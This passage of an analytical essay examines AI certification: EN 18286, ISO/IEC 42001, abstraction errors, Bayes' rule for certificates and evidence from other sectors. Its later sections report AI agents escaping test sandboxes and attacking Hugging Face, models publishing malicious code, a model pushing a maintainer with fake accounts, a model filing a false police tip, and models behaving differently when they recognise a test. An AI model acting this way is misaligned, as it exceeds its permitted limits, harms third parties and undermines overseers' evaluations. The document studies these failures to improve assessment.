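The paper found enough public evidence to assess 51 of its 159 requirements, and recorded nonconformities on 50 and conformity on one. Reports on a crash describe what went wrong and seldom mention routine work that went well, so this result does not show that an audit against the standard would have failed Cruise on almost everything. The assessment also relied on reports that had already explained the crash, which an auditor visiting in September 2023 would not have had.

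The nonconformities fall into four groups.

- In governance, Cruise had deficiencies in communication, escalation and management review.
- In perception, the vehicle did not keep track of where the pedestrian was.
- In control, the software chose to pull over when it should have stayed still.
- In human supervision, remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre was complete.

An audit before the crash would have had a fair chance of finding the governance problems. Clause 7.4 requires an organisation to determine what it communicates, when and to whom, so an auditor could have asked who checks that reports to regulators are complete. California's utilities regulator later ordered Cruise to show why it should not be penalised for incomplete information and misleading public comments. An auditor might also have asked how quickly remote staff can stop a vehicle, though the standard sets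 no time limit.

The perception and control faults would have been much harder to find. The taxi pulled over because engineers had programmed it to do so after a collision. An auditor could have confirmed that they had analysed the manoeuvre, tested it against the company's criteria and obtained approval, even if nobody had asked what would happen if a person were under the car. Finding the problem would have required someone to think of that situation and test the vehicle in it. *CEDAR-42001* recommends more varied test scenarios, a safe stationary state after a collision, and controls that hold the vehicle until a person confirms it may move. It adds that this kind of work needs evidence from outside the management-system audit.

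The paper gives the same grade, major nonconformity, to Cruise's disclosure practices and to the taxi's behaviour after the collision. Cruise could correct its disclosure practices by changing who reviews its reports, but correcting the taxi's behaviour required engineers to change the software. A buyer who read only the grades could not tell which problem was in the taxi.

### How the presumption of conformity works

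EN 18286 gives the provider less freedom to decide what counts as quality. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which includes the October 2025 draft of the standard, defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, where quality includes the expectations of customers. If Birch followed EN 18286, it could not call its tool good merely because employers liked it. The provider still decides which AI systems its quality management system covers and sets its own quality objectives, but it must take the AI Act's requirements into account in both.

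The standard also has a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, the presumption of conformity, which comes about in several steps.

The European Commission starts by asking the standards bodies for a standard. In May 2023, it asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

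The joint committee JTC 21 then writes a draft, which goes to the national standards bodies for comment and a vote. EN 18286 reached the comment stage in October 2025, and the standards bodies adopted the final text on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. The drafting has drawn criticism because it is hard for outsiders to follow. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for the process to be more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

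A standard adopted by the standards bodies creates the presumption of conformity only once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission did this for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, making it the first standard cited under the AI Act. A provider that followed EN 18286 in August therefore lacked the presumption that a provider with the same procedures had in November.

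From then on, a provider that meets the standard can more easily show that it complies with the law, though it does not have to use the standard. An earlier European Union law on the marketing of products describes the presumption as a way to encourage companies to use harmonised standards, which are written at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies only to requirements that the standard covers, as the Commission noted when it renewed its request in June 2025.

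A regulator can still rebut the presumption. Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. If one finds that a system breaks the law, it can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, whatever standard the provider followed. The main effect of the presumption is to put the burden of proof on the authority. A member state or the Commission can also object to the standard itself, as France did over mobile phones, and a successful objection affects every company that relies on that standard.

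Under Article 82 of the AI Act, authorities can require a provider to take measures against a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even if its AI system complies with the Act. The Act therefore does not treat compliance as proof of safety, even when that compliance is actual rather than presumed.

None of these steps requires a certificate. For a hiring tool, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. Alder could follow EN 18286, rely on the presumption and sell its tool without an outside audit.

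### What EN 18286 covers

A harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that relates its clauses to the legal provisions they are meant to cover. This annex is the place to start when assessing the presumption of conformity, because it shows what the presumption covers, as a scope statement does for a certificate.

CEN-CENELEC present EN 18286 as a clearer route to showing conformity with the AI Act, especially Article 17. That article requires providers of high-risk systems to have a documented quality management system, including procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. This duty applies to the company, while Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the systems themselves, covering risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness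 and cybersecurity.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 treats an organisation's processes separately from the compliance of its AI systems. It lists the requirements for systems, and the provider must choose how to show compliance with each. The options are a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, a specification adopted by the Commission, another standard, or the provider's own technical solution. The draft's example of the last option is a maker of fall detectors that develops its own approach from a detailed study of the risks.

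Under EN 18286, Alder needs a strategy for showing that its tool is accurate enough, people responsible for that strategy, and records that they carried it out. If it has these, the presumption helps it show that it complies with Article 17, but Alder has to show by other means that the tool meets the accuracy requirement in Article 15. The same goes for the quality of the training data under Article 10 and for human oversight under Article 14.

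Some descriptions of the standard blur this difference. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the contribution of ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting. It promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI" and mentions that the standard addresses human oversight and data quality. The standard does this by requiring providers to have procedures for both, but a reader could easily think that conformity shows the data is good.

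The standards that would provide more evidence about the AI systems themselves are not ready. CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft on AI risk management, which lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable, went out for comment. A draft on cybersecurity, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which has the same main title as EN 18286, followed in the middle of the year. According to the European Parliament's briefing, every harmonised standard for the Act except EN 18286 was still under development in October. The Commission has not asked for standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

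These delays helped to change the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists late standards among the reasons compliance became a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. A vendor that advertises conformity with EN 18286 in December 2026 is preparing for its duties a year early. This suggests good planning, but a regulator will have had no occasion to check the result.

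### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption

Only European standards that the Commission requested and then cited in the Official Journal give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001 for use anywhere in the world, and the Commission has not cited it under the Act. CEN and CENELEC may adopt an existing international standard in response to a Commission request, but they wrote a new one for quality management.

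There was a good reason to write a new standard. Dhiman points out that the AI Act attaches duties to particular systems, according to their intended purpose, and to roles such as provider and user. ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes. A company could leave a high-risk system out of the scope of its management system and keep its certificate, but the Act would still apply to that system. The company could also set its criteria to allow a risk that the Act would require it to reduce.

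Consultants often publish tables that match the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 to articles of the AI Act. Dhiman finds these tables useful but warns that they make the two look interchangeable. The draft of EN 18286 has a similar table in an annex on its correspondence with ISO/IEC 42001. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should be able to reuse much of its work, such as document control and internal audits. It is probably better prepared for the Act than a company that has done nothing, but it cannot answer a regulator by showing its certificate.

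Colorado's original AI law gave the standard more legal weight. It recognised ISO/IEC 42001, together with a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a basis for a defence against liability. Dhiman reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026.

### The case for process standards

Even so, buyers have several reasons to consider an organisation's processes as well as tests of its product.

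Hiring tools change often, and Alder retrains its model every few months. A laboratory test describes only the version tested, so a certificate based on it could be out of date before an employer signs the contract. A rule requiring Alder to repeat its tests after each retraining and hold back any model that fails still applies to later versions. The draft of EN 18286 has separate clauses on changes to a system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

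A good process can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. Product tests look for known faults, and AI systems fail in ways their makers did not expect. The draft defines a complaint as a claim that a system breaks the rules or "has caused or is causing harm". An applicant who suspects her career gap counted against her could make such a complaint without naming any rule. If ten others did the same, a company that reads its complaints would have a reason to investigate, even though its tests had found nothing.

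Both standards also require a company to assign responsibilities and document what it did. When something goes wrong, an investigator can find out who accepted the risk and on what evidence. Birch's limit of 50 is a poor one, but it is written down and a manager signed it, so a journalist, a customer or a court can ask that manager to defend it. If ignoring career gaps were only an unwritten habit, it would be hard even to establish that anyone had made a decision. But the value of these records depends on the company's honesty, and at Cruise the reporting itself was part of the problem.

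The best reason to treat process certification as evidence about an AI system is that a process standard can require product tests. The clause on verification and validation in the draft of EN 18286 suggests checking risks to fundamental rights through testing in real-world conditions, review by independent experts and consultation with the people a system may affect. A company that did all of this seriously would learn a good deal about its system. But the suggestions are in a note, so a provider can choose other methods.

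Premise 4 is therefore weak where the company chooses the tests, the pass mark and the harms that count. It becomes stronger the more of these the standard sets, because conformity then depends more on how the product performs. If EN 18286 required every hiring tool to stay below a stated rate of wrongly rejected applicants, an audit of the process would also be evidence about the tool.

Makers of industrial control systems deal with the problem by combining two kinds of standard. *CEDAR-42001* cites ISO/IEC 27001, which covers security management, and the IEC 62443 series, which covers the equipment and includes requirements for components and security levels. A power company can ask for both. The plan for the AI Act is similar, with EN 18286 for the provider's organisation and other standards for areas such as risk management and cybersecurity. For now, only the part about the organisation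 is in force.

Until the other standards are available, an employer can use a process certificate to ask for evidence about the product. If Alder's certificate covers the tool, Alder should have an impact assessment, criteria for acceptable risk and a test report for each retraining. The employer can ask to see these documents and ask when a test result last stopped a release. If Alder says that none of the six retrained models failed, either its models are unusually good or its tests are too easy, and the reports should help the employer decide which.

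## Why a result for one part or version may not hold for the system in use

Suppose an outside laboratory examined Alder's ranking model in March and found similar error rates for every group it compared. By the time the employer signs the contract in September, Alder has retrained the model twice, added a feature that summarises each CV, and built a special version for one large customer. Premise 5 is that the laboratory's findings from March still hold for the system the employer uses in September.

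A result for one part or version may not hold for the system in use, even if the laboratory did everything right. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit may be correct about the item it examined and still wrong "in the way that matters" about the company's overall risk. They describe four such abstraction errors.

### The four abstraction errors

The first, portfolio blindness, is judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. AI developers keep many versions of their models at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The laboratory's report on Alder's standard tool gives no information about the special version, which Alder may have trained on the large customer's hiring records.

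Configuration drift can occur even when the model stays the same. A vendor can change the standing instructions sent with every request, the filters on inputs and outputs, the databases the model searches or the tools it can use. Alder's tool, for example, might send borderline CVs to a recruiter and reject the rest automatically. If recruiters complain about the workload and Alder narrows the borderline band, the tool will automatically reject more people, even though the model that the laboratory tested has not changed.

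Brundage and colleagues call the third error non-compositional safety: safe parts can form an unsafe whole. Alder's new feature might write accurate summaries that leave out jobs from more than ten years ago, and Alder's ranking model might rank full CVs fairly. But if Alder feeds the summaries to the model, a woman who had a long career before a break loses most of the evidence in her favour. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe. A few properties combine predictably. For example, if a vendor trains two models on the same records with differential-privacy budgets of 1 and 2, and no allowance for failure, the budget for the pair is at most 3.

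The fourth error, boundary mismatch, occurs when a company protects its product well and its internal systems badly. Alder might require strong passwords from customers but keep the model on a server that every contractor can reach. Anyone who copied the model could run it without the product's safeguards, and anyone who altered it could change every customer's rankings. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies.

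### Fifty steps at 99.5%

The third error is easiest to quantify for an agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions. If an agent is right at each step 99.5% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that it completes 50 steps without an error is

$$0.995^{50} \approx 0.78.$$

If an agent has a 0.5% chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, more than a fifth of its 50-step tasks will contain at least one error. With 200 steps, the chance of an error-free task falls to 37%, and with 1,000 steps it is below 1%. To complete 50 steps without error 99% of the time, the agent could make only about one error in 5,000 steps. Fifty steps is a short task by current standards. In one test run that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, investigated in 2026, the model took more than 1,800 actions.

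Errors are often correlated because the same weakness causes many of them. If a task has 50 steps and the average error rate is 0.5% per step, the errors could be distributed in very different ways. At one extreme, 25% of tasks contain exactly one error and the rest contain none. At the other, 0.5% of tasks go wrong at every step and the rest are perfect. If a laboratory reports only the error rate per step, the buyer cannot distinguish between these cases. Concentrated errors are better for most people but much worse for a few. A hiring tool, for example, might misjudge applicants with foreign diplomas every time.

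Checks can also catch errors before they do harm. If a reviewer catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the chance of completing 50 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 78% to 97.5%. This assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch any error, which is doubtful if it relies on the same information as the agent. Anthropic ran a monitor, built on one of its own models, on the record of a serious incident in which an agent's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

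### Safety in a setting

Engineers distinguish a reliable part from a safe system. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but whether doing so causes harm depends on what surrounds it. After a collision, Cruise's driverless taxi pulled over as programmed, which was dangerous because a pedestrian was under the car.

Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a program that predicts when equipment will fail. The prediction has little direct effect. The risk comes from how operators read it, how the maintenance schedule changes, and whether staff learn to ignore warnings after false alarms. Two factories could therefore run identical copies of the program, and only one might have an accident.

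Bisconti and Galisai propose that a provider first declare the intended purpose, operating conditions and foreseeable misuse, and then work out the hazards. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot complete the first step, because customers will choose the purposes later. A certifier can measure how often the model invents references, but the harm depends on how the model is used, since an invented reference that is a nuisance in a student's first draft is dangerous in a dosage table.

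*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's essay on AI certification, describes a case in which the setting made an ordinary action harmful. Someone had assigned Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a police tip form. The model wrote in the form that it remembered seeing someone near the scene, then submitted it. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators. Customers want models that can fill in forms, and a test on shopping sites would have counted filling one in as a success.

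Testing a model before its uses are known is still worthwhile for harms that are serious almost everywhere, such as helping someone build a weapon. It can also give customers a starting point for their own assessments. But a certificate issued at that stage cannot show that the model is safe in a hospital or a personnel department, because nobody has examined it there yet.

### The attack on Hugging Face

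In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to look for solutions to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 that exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

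All four abstraction errors could have misled someone who judged OpenAI by ChatGPT. An internal research model drove most of the attack, and CyberScoop reports that only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. OpenAI had also not applied the safeguards it uses for customers, and its monitors of the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that running models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Accurate assessments of the model alone and of ChatGPT could therefore find very different risks.

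OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, but agents escaped through flaws in an internal service connected to it. Because the agents could communicate, each discovery became available to the others. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70%. If the agents share a message board, one success can free all of them instead of just one, a risk that testing a single agent would miss.

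Finally, the agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or how its products worked. If so, OpenAI's defences failed around its research systems but held around its products.

It is unclear whether any of OpenAI's certificates covered this activity. OpenAI's published list of product certifications names services such as ChatGPT Enterprise, and the research model was never a product. But an ISO/IEC 27001 scope can include internal systems, and OpenAI does not discuss certificates in its account of the incident. A customer would need the scope statement to find out. Even a certificate that covered the research systems would have concerned information security, not what a model does when it cannot finish its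 task.

OpenAI also set the scope of the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events fell in that week. But according to OpenAI's own timeline, one agent first messaged another on 12 May, and agents took over one of the company's research clusters on 19 July.

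### What Anthropic's tests missed

On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", where misalignment means behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

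Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 extensively before release and judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of an older model, Opus 4.8. It had also noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user's benefit, but it did not know how severe this tendency could become. It had never run a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

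Anthropic then built such an exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8, although the two models had looked alike before release. The figure for Sonnet 4.6, another older model, was 27%. But in a separate exercise on breaking out of a restricted environment, Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Mythos 5, making an attempt in 70% of runs compared with 59%. Anthropic cautions that its automated tester actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

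Tests can also miss a change that matters. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. If a certifier had already approved the version trained with the exercises, the test results would have suggested that the other version did not need a new assessment.

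Brundage and colleagues recommend judging the company as a whole to avoid abstraction errors. This would help with research models that outsiders have never heard of, but it would not catch every problem. In the Anthropic case, the company had access to all its own models, records and staff, and still missed the problem because nobody had thought of the right test.

### When a model recognises a test

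The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. It reviewed 122 test runs of several companies' models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. A human refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. The tests did not reflect commercial use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the models ran without their usual security safeguards.

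In October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis based on replays of the incident. For AISI's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) stopped the record just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work so far. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulation.

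As the edits accumulated, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though the gap depended partly on the wording of the question. An assessor who only questioned these models could therefore have judged them much more favourably than one who watched them work.

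AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why Anthropic's newer models attacked less often. Brinsa reports that, in Anthropic's replays, these models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5, and that Anthropic doubts this is because they recognised the test. AISI found that the reasoning of newer Anthropic models more often mentions a possible test, and that such mentions generally precede a decision not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the improvement in Opus 5.5, one of the newest models. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trustworthy.

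A model's awareness of tests could mislead a certifier. Suppose two models each attack in 40% of the runs in which they do not suspect a test, and never attack when they do. The older model suspects a test in 25% of runs and the newer one in 90%, so the certifier records attacks in 30% of the older model's runs and 4% of the newer one's. In real use, where neither suspects a test, both would attack equally often, even though the newer model looked much safer in testing.

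A certifier who looks only at runs in which the model shows no suspicion of being tested may still get a misleading result. In its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model did not always express its awareness of tests in words. The selected runs may also differ from the others in a way that affects the result.

The bias may also make a model look less safe than it is. When Anthropic's models took severely harmful actions in its simulated security exercise, they treated at least part of the situation as fake in their reasoning. A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it takes its surroundings for a harmless simulation, and better if it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

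Anthropic has some evidence that training made a real difference. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more exercises on respecting limits averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. That measurement also came from simulations, though, so the doubt remains. Better training and greater awareness may both have contributed. AISI's caution seems the better basis for a certificate that people will read as a prediction about real use.

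AISI recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 had also written that real people were simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model may have recognised the test. AISI also builds more realistic tests, including a simulation of a coding agent inside an AI company, but it cannot insist on running them. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

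### Conditions, reassessment and permissions

Testers can address these problems by stating the conditions under which a result is valid. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Alder's laboratory could write that its result applies to the March model, for full CVs in English, with a recruiter reading every borderline case. The employer would then know that the result does not cover the CV summaries or the special version. Bisconti and Galisai would add a list of functions and interactions not yet tested.

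Another approach is to reassess the system when something changes. Full tests after every change could be too expensive for a vendor that retrains every few months, so Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers decide in advance what to monitor continuously, what to test periodically and which changes require a formal reassessment. Alder might compare selection rates every week, repeat the laboratory's test after each retraining, and commission another assessment if it adds a new kind of job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, because the most worrying behaviour of that earlier model emerged only after Anthropic's staff had begun to use it.

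Both remedies depend on somebody noticing that a condition has failed. In Anthropic's incidents, one stated condition was that there was no internet connection, which was false from the start. The company first searched about 141,000 records and missed one of the four incidents. It later searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant. A validity condition therefore needs an alarm to signal when it fails and a person with the authority to suspend the approval.

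Brinsa proposes tying approval to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and safeguards. An assistant that drafts an email for a person to check would need a different approval from an agent that can send the email itself, even if both use the same model. If an agent meant to be isolated turned out to have internet access, its approval would have to be reviewed again. This would suit general-purpose models because an assessor could examine a definite set of powers without knowing every future use.

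Writing the list of permissions is hard. The instructions in the police-tip case forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention ordinary forms. It would be safer to list what the agent may do and have software block everything else. The number of configurations also grows quickly as tools are added. Ten optional tools, each on or off, give 1,024 configurations, and no certifier will test them all.

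Approving the most powerful configuration and assuming that the rest are safer would not always work, because taking away an agent's ability to stop technically makes it less powerful but can make it more dangerous. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when it could no longer reach its target, but it had no way to do so and went on to break into other organisations' systems.

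For Alder's tool, the list could be short. The tool may read and rank applications, but only a recruiter may reject anyone. If Alder later lets the tool send rejection letters on its own, the approval should lapse even if the ranking model has not changed since March, because an applicant could then be rejected over a wrong ranking before any recruiter had seen it.

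## How much a certificate should change a reader's confidence

A false certificate is useless to the employer, even if it has the right scope and covers the right property. Premise 6 is that the certificate is true. Buyers can seldom check this directly because they were not at the audit, but they can ask how often good and bad vendors obtain the certificate and what has happened at companies that hold similar ones.

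### Bayes' rule for certificates

Suppose 70% of the companies that sell hiring tools are sound, and 90% of the sound ones hold a particular certificate. These two figures do not tell an employer how far to trust a vendor that holds it, because the answer also depends on how many unsound vendors hold it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines all three figures. With S for sound, U for unsound and C for certified,

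$$P(S \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(C \mid S)\,P(S) + P(C \mid U)\,P(U)}.$$

Out of 1,000 vendors, 700 are sound, and 630 of these hold the certificate. If 10% of the 300 unsound vendors (30) also hold it, 630 of the 660 certified vendors are sound, or 95%. If 60% of the unsound vendors (180) hold it, only 630 of the 810 certified vendors are sound, or 78%.

The certificate can even be evidence against a vendor. Sound vendors might already have plenty of customers, so that only 30% of them obtain it, while 60% of unsound vendors obtain it to reassure buyers. Among 1,000 vendors, 700 of them sound, 390 would then be certified, and 210 of those would be sound. That is 54%, lower than the 70% the employer started with.

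| Sound vendors that hold it | Unsound vendors that hold it | Chance that a certified vendor is sound | Chance that an uncertified vendor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 60% | 78% | 37% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 80% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. The employer multiplies the starting odds that a vendor is sound, 7 to 3, by the ratio of the first column to the second, which is 9, 1.5 or 0.5. A certificate raises confidence only if this ratio is above 1.

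The ratio depends on what "sound" means. If a sound vendor is one that meets the standard's requirements, then any certificate held by an unsound vendor is false, and better auditing would lower the figures in the second column. If a sound vendor is one whose tool is fair, many unsound vendors may hold accurate certificates for information security. Better auditing would then do little to lower those figures, because the auditors weren't checking for fairness.

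How much several certificates add beyond the first depends on how independent they are. If four independent certificates each have a ratio of 1.5, together they raise the employer's confidence from 70% to 92%. But if one consultant prepared the evidence for all four and the auditors accepted it without checking, the last three add almost nothing, and confidence stays near 78%, the level after one certificate.

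### TRUSTe's privacy seal

Economists call it adverse selection when the people most eager to accept an offer are the ones the other side least wants to attract. Lifelong smokers, for example, have more reason than others to buy life insurance. Certification has the same problem if the certificate is easy to get and untrustworthy companies gain most from it.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, looked for this among websites that displayed the privacy seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind. To measure trustworthiness independently of the certifier, he used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave a new email address to each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs each site offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman applied these ratings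 to about half a million of the most visited sites, and disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| Seal | Certified sites rated untrustworthy | Other sites rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

An untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely as a trustworthy one to hold TRUSTe's seal, so by Bayes' rule the seal should have lowered a reader's confidence in a site. The association remained after Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and whether it was a .com or a .org. It was weaker but still statistically significant among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

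BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, evaluated applicants in more detail than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. That probably explains some of the difference, but the BBBOnLine figure is uncertain. At the general rate, about seven of its 287 sites would have failed, so the fact that only three did could be due to chance.

When an earlier version of the findings circulated, TRUSTe (2006) rejected them in a blog post, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. The changes are a reasonable point in its favour, but the rejection rate is less reassuring. If 30 of every 100 applicants were unsound and TRUSTe turned down 12, all of them unsound, then 18 of the 88 sites it certified, about a fifth, would be unsound.

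Some of the seals on bad sites may have been accurate. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered free gifts, and an address entered there received 485 emails a week. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share users' addresses, and TRUSTe's rules required sites to disclose such practices but did not limit the volume of email. A visitor who took the seal as a promise of good behaviour was relying on premise 2. Edelman's figures therefore measure how misleading the seal was to an ordinary user, which is what a buyer needs to know, but not how often TRUSTe broke its own rules.

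The quality of the membership also fell as it grew. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 later received a bad rating from SiteAdvisor, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman suggests that the respectable early members gave the seal a reputation that later members could profit from while users were slow to notice the change. He had only recent ratings, so the trend depends on the assumption that sites that behaved badly later had always behaved badly.

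### Injuries and pollution at certified companies

Evidence from workplaces is more favourable. OHSAS 18001 was the leading standard for managing health and safety at work until ISO 45001 replaced it. Like other management system standards, it required procedures but set no maximum number of injuries. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, asked whether certified workplaces were safer. An earlier version of the study, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance*, describes their unusually good data, which combined certification records from some of the world's largest certifiers with the US government's injury data for individual workplaces.

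The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces and found that certification led to about 20% fewer cases of illness and injury, according to BSI. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* reports that certified workplaces were already safer than others before certification. Both companies sell certification. BSI overstates the result by saying that the research "conclusively" proved the benefit, since nobody assigned workplaces to certification at random. A new manager who cared about safety, for example, could have both sought the certificate and reduced injuries.

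This uncertainty matters less to a buyer than to a government that wants to make certification compulsory. If careful companies are the ones that seek certification, a buyer can use the certificate to identify them, even if certification changes nothing about them. If certification were compulsory, careless companies would be certified too, and the certificate would no longer distinguish the careful ones.

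Other evidence on who seeks certification points the opposite way. The podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system* mentions two Spanish studies, both much smaller than the American one, in which companies that chose certification had worse incident rates at the time than those that did not. This need not mean that the standard failed, because companies with many accidents have good reason to adopt a safety standard. The podcast adds that some earlier research had data only for whole companies, parts of which were uncertified, which makes any effect of certification harder to detect. For the same reason, Birch's certificate for its Leeds office is a poor guide to its engineers.

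Standards for quality and the environment have had some success as well. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were far more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster in sales and employment. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American industrial sites and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, cut their pollution more than the others.

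These effects are real but modest. If similar uncertified workplaces had five injuries a year for every hundred workers, a 20% reduction would leave four. Anyone choosing between two otherwise identical employers should prefer the certified one, but should still ask about its safety precautions.

ISO/IEC 27001 is harder to judge by outcomes, because a company can lose data without noticing, whereas an injured worker usually knows about the injury. A certified company with better monitoring may therefore report more breaches than a careless one. A fair comparison would need outsiders to look for weaknesses in certified and uncertified companies in the same way, much as SiteAdvisor's software did for websites.

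### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety, child labour and working hours. RINA based the certificate on an inspection by a local subcontractor.

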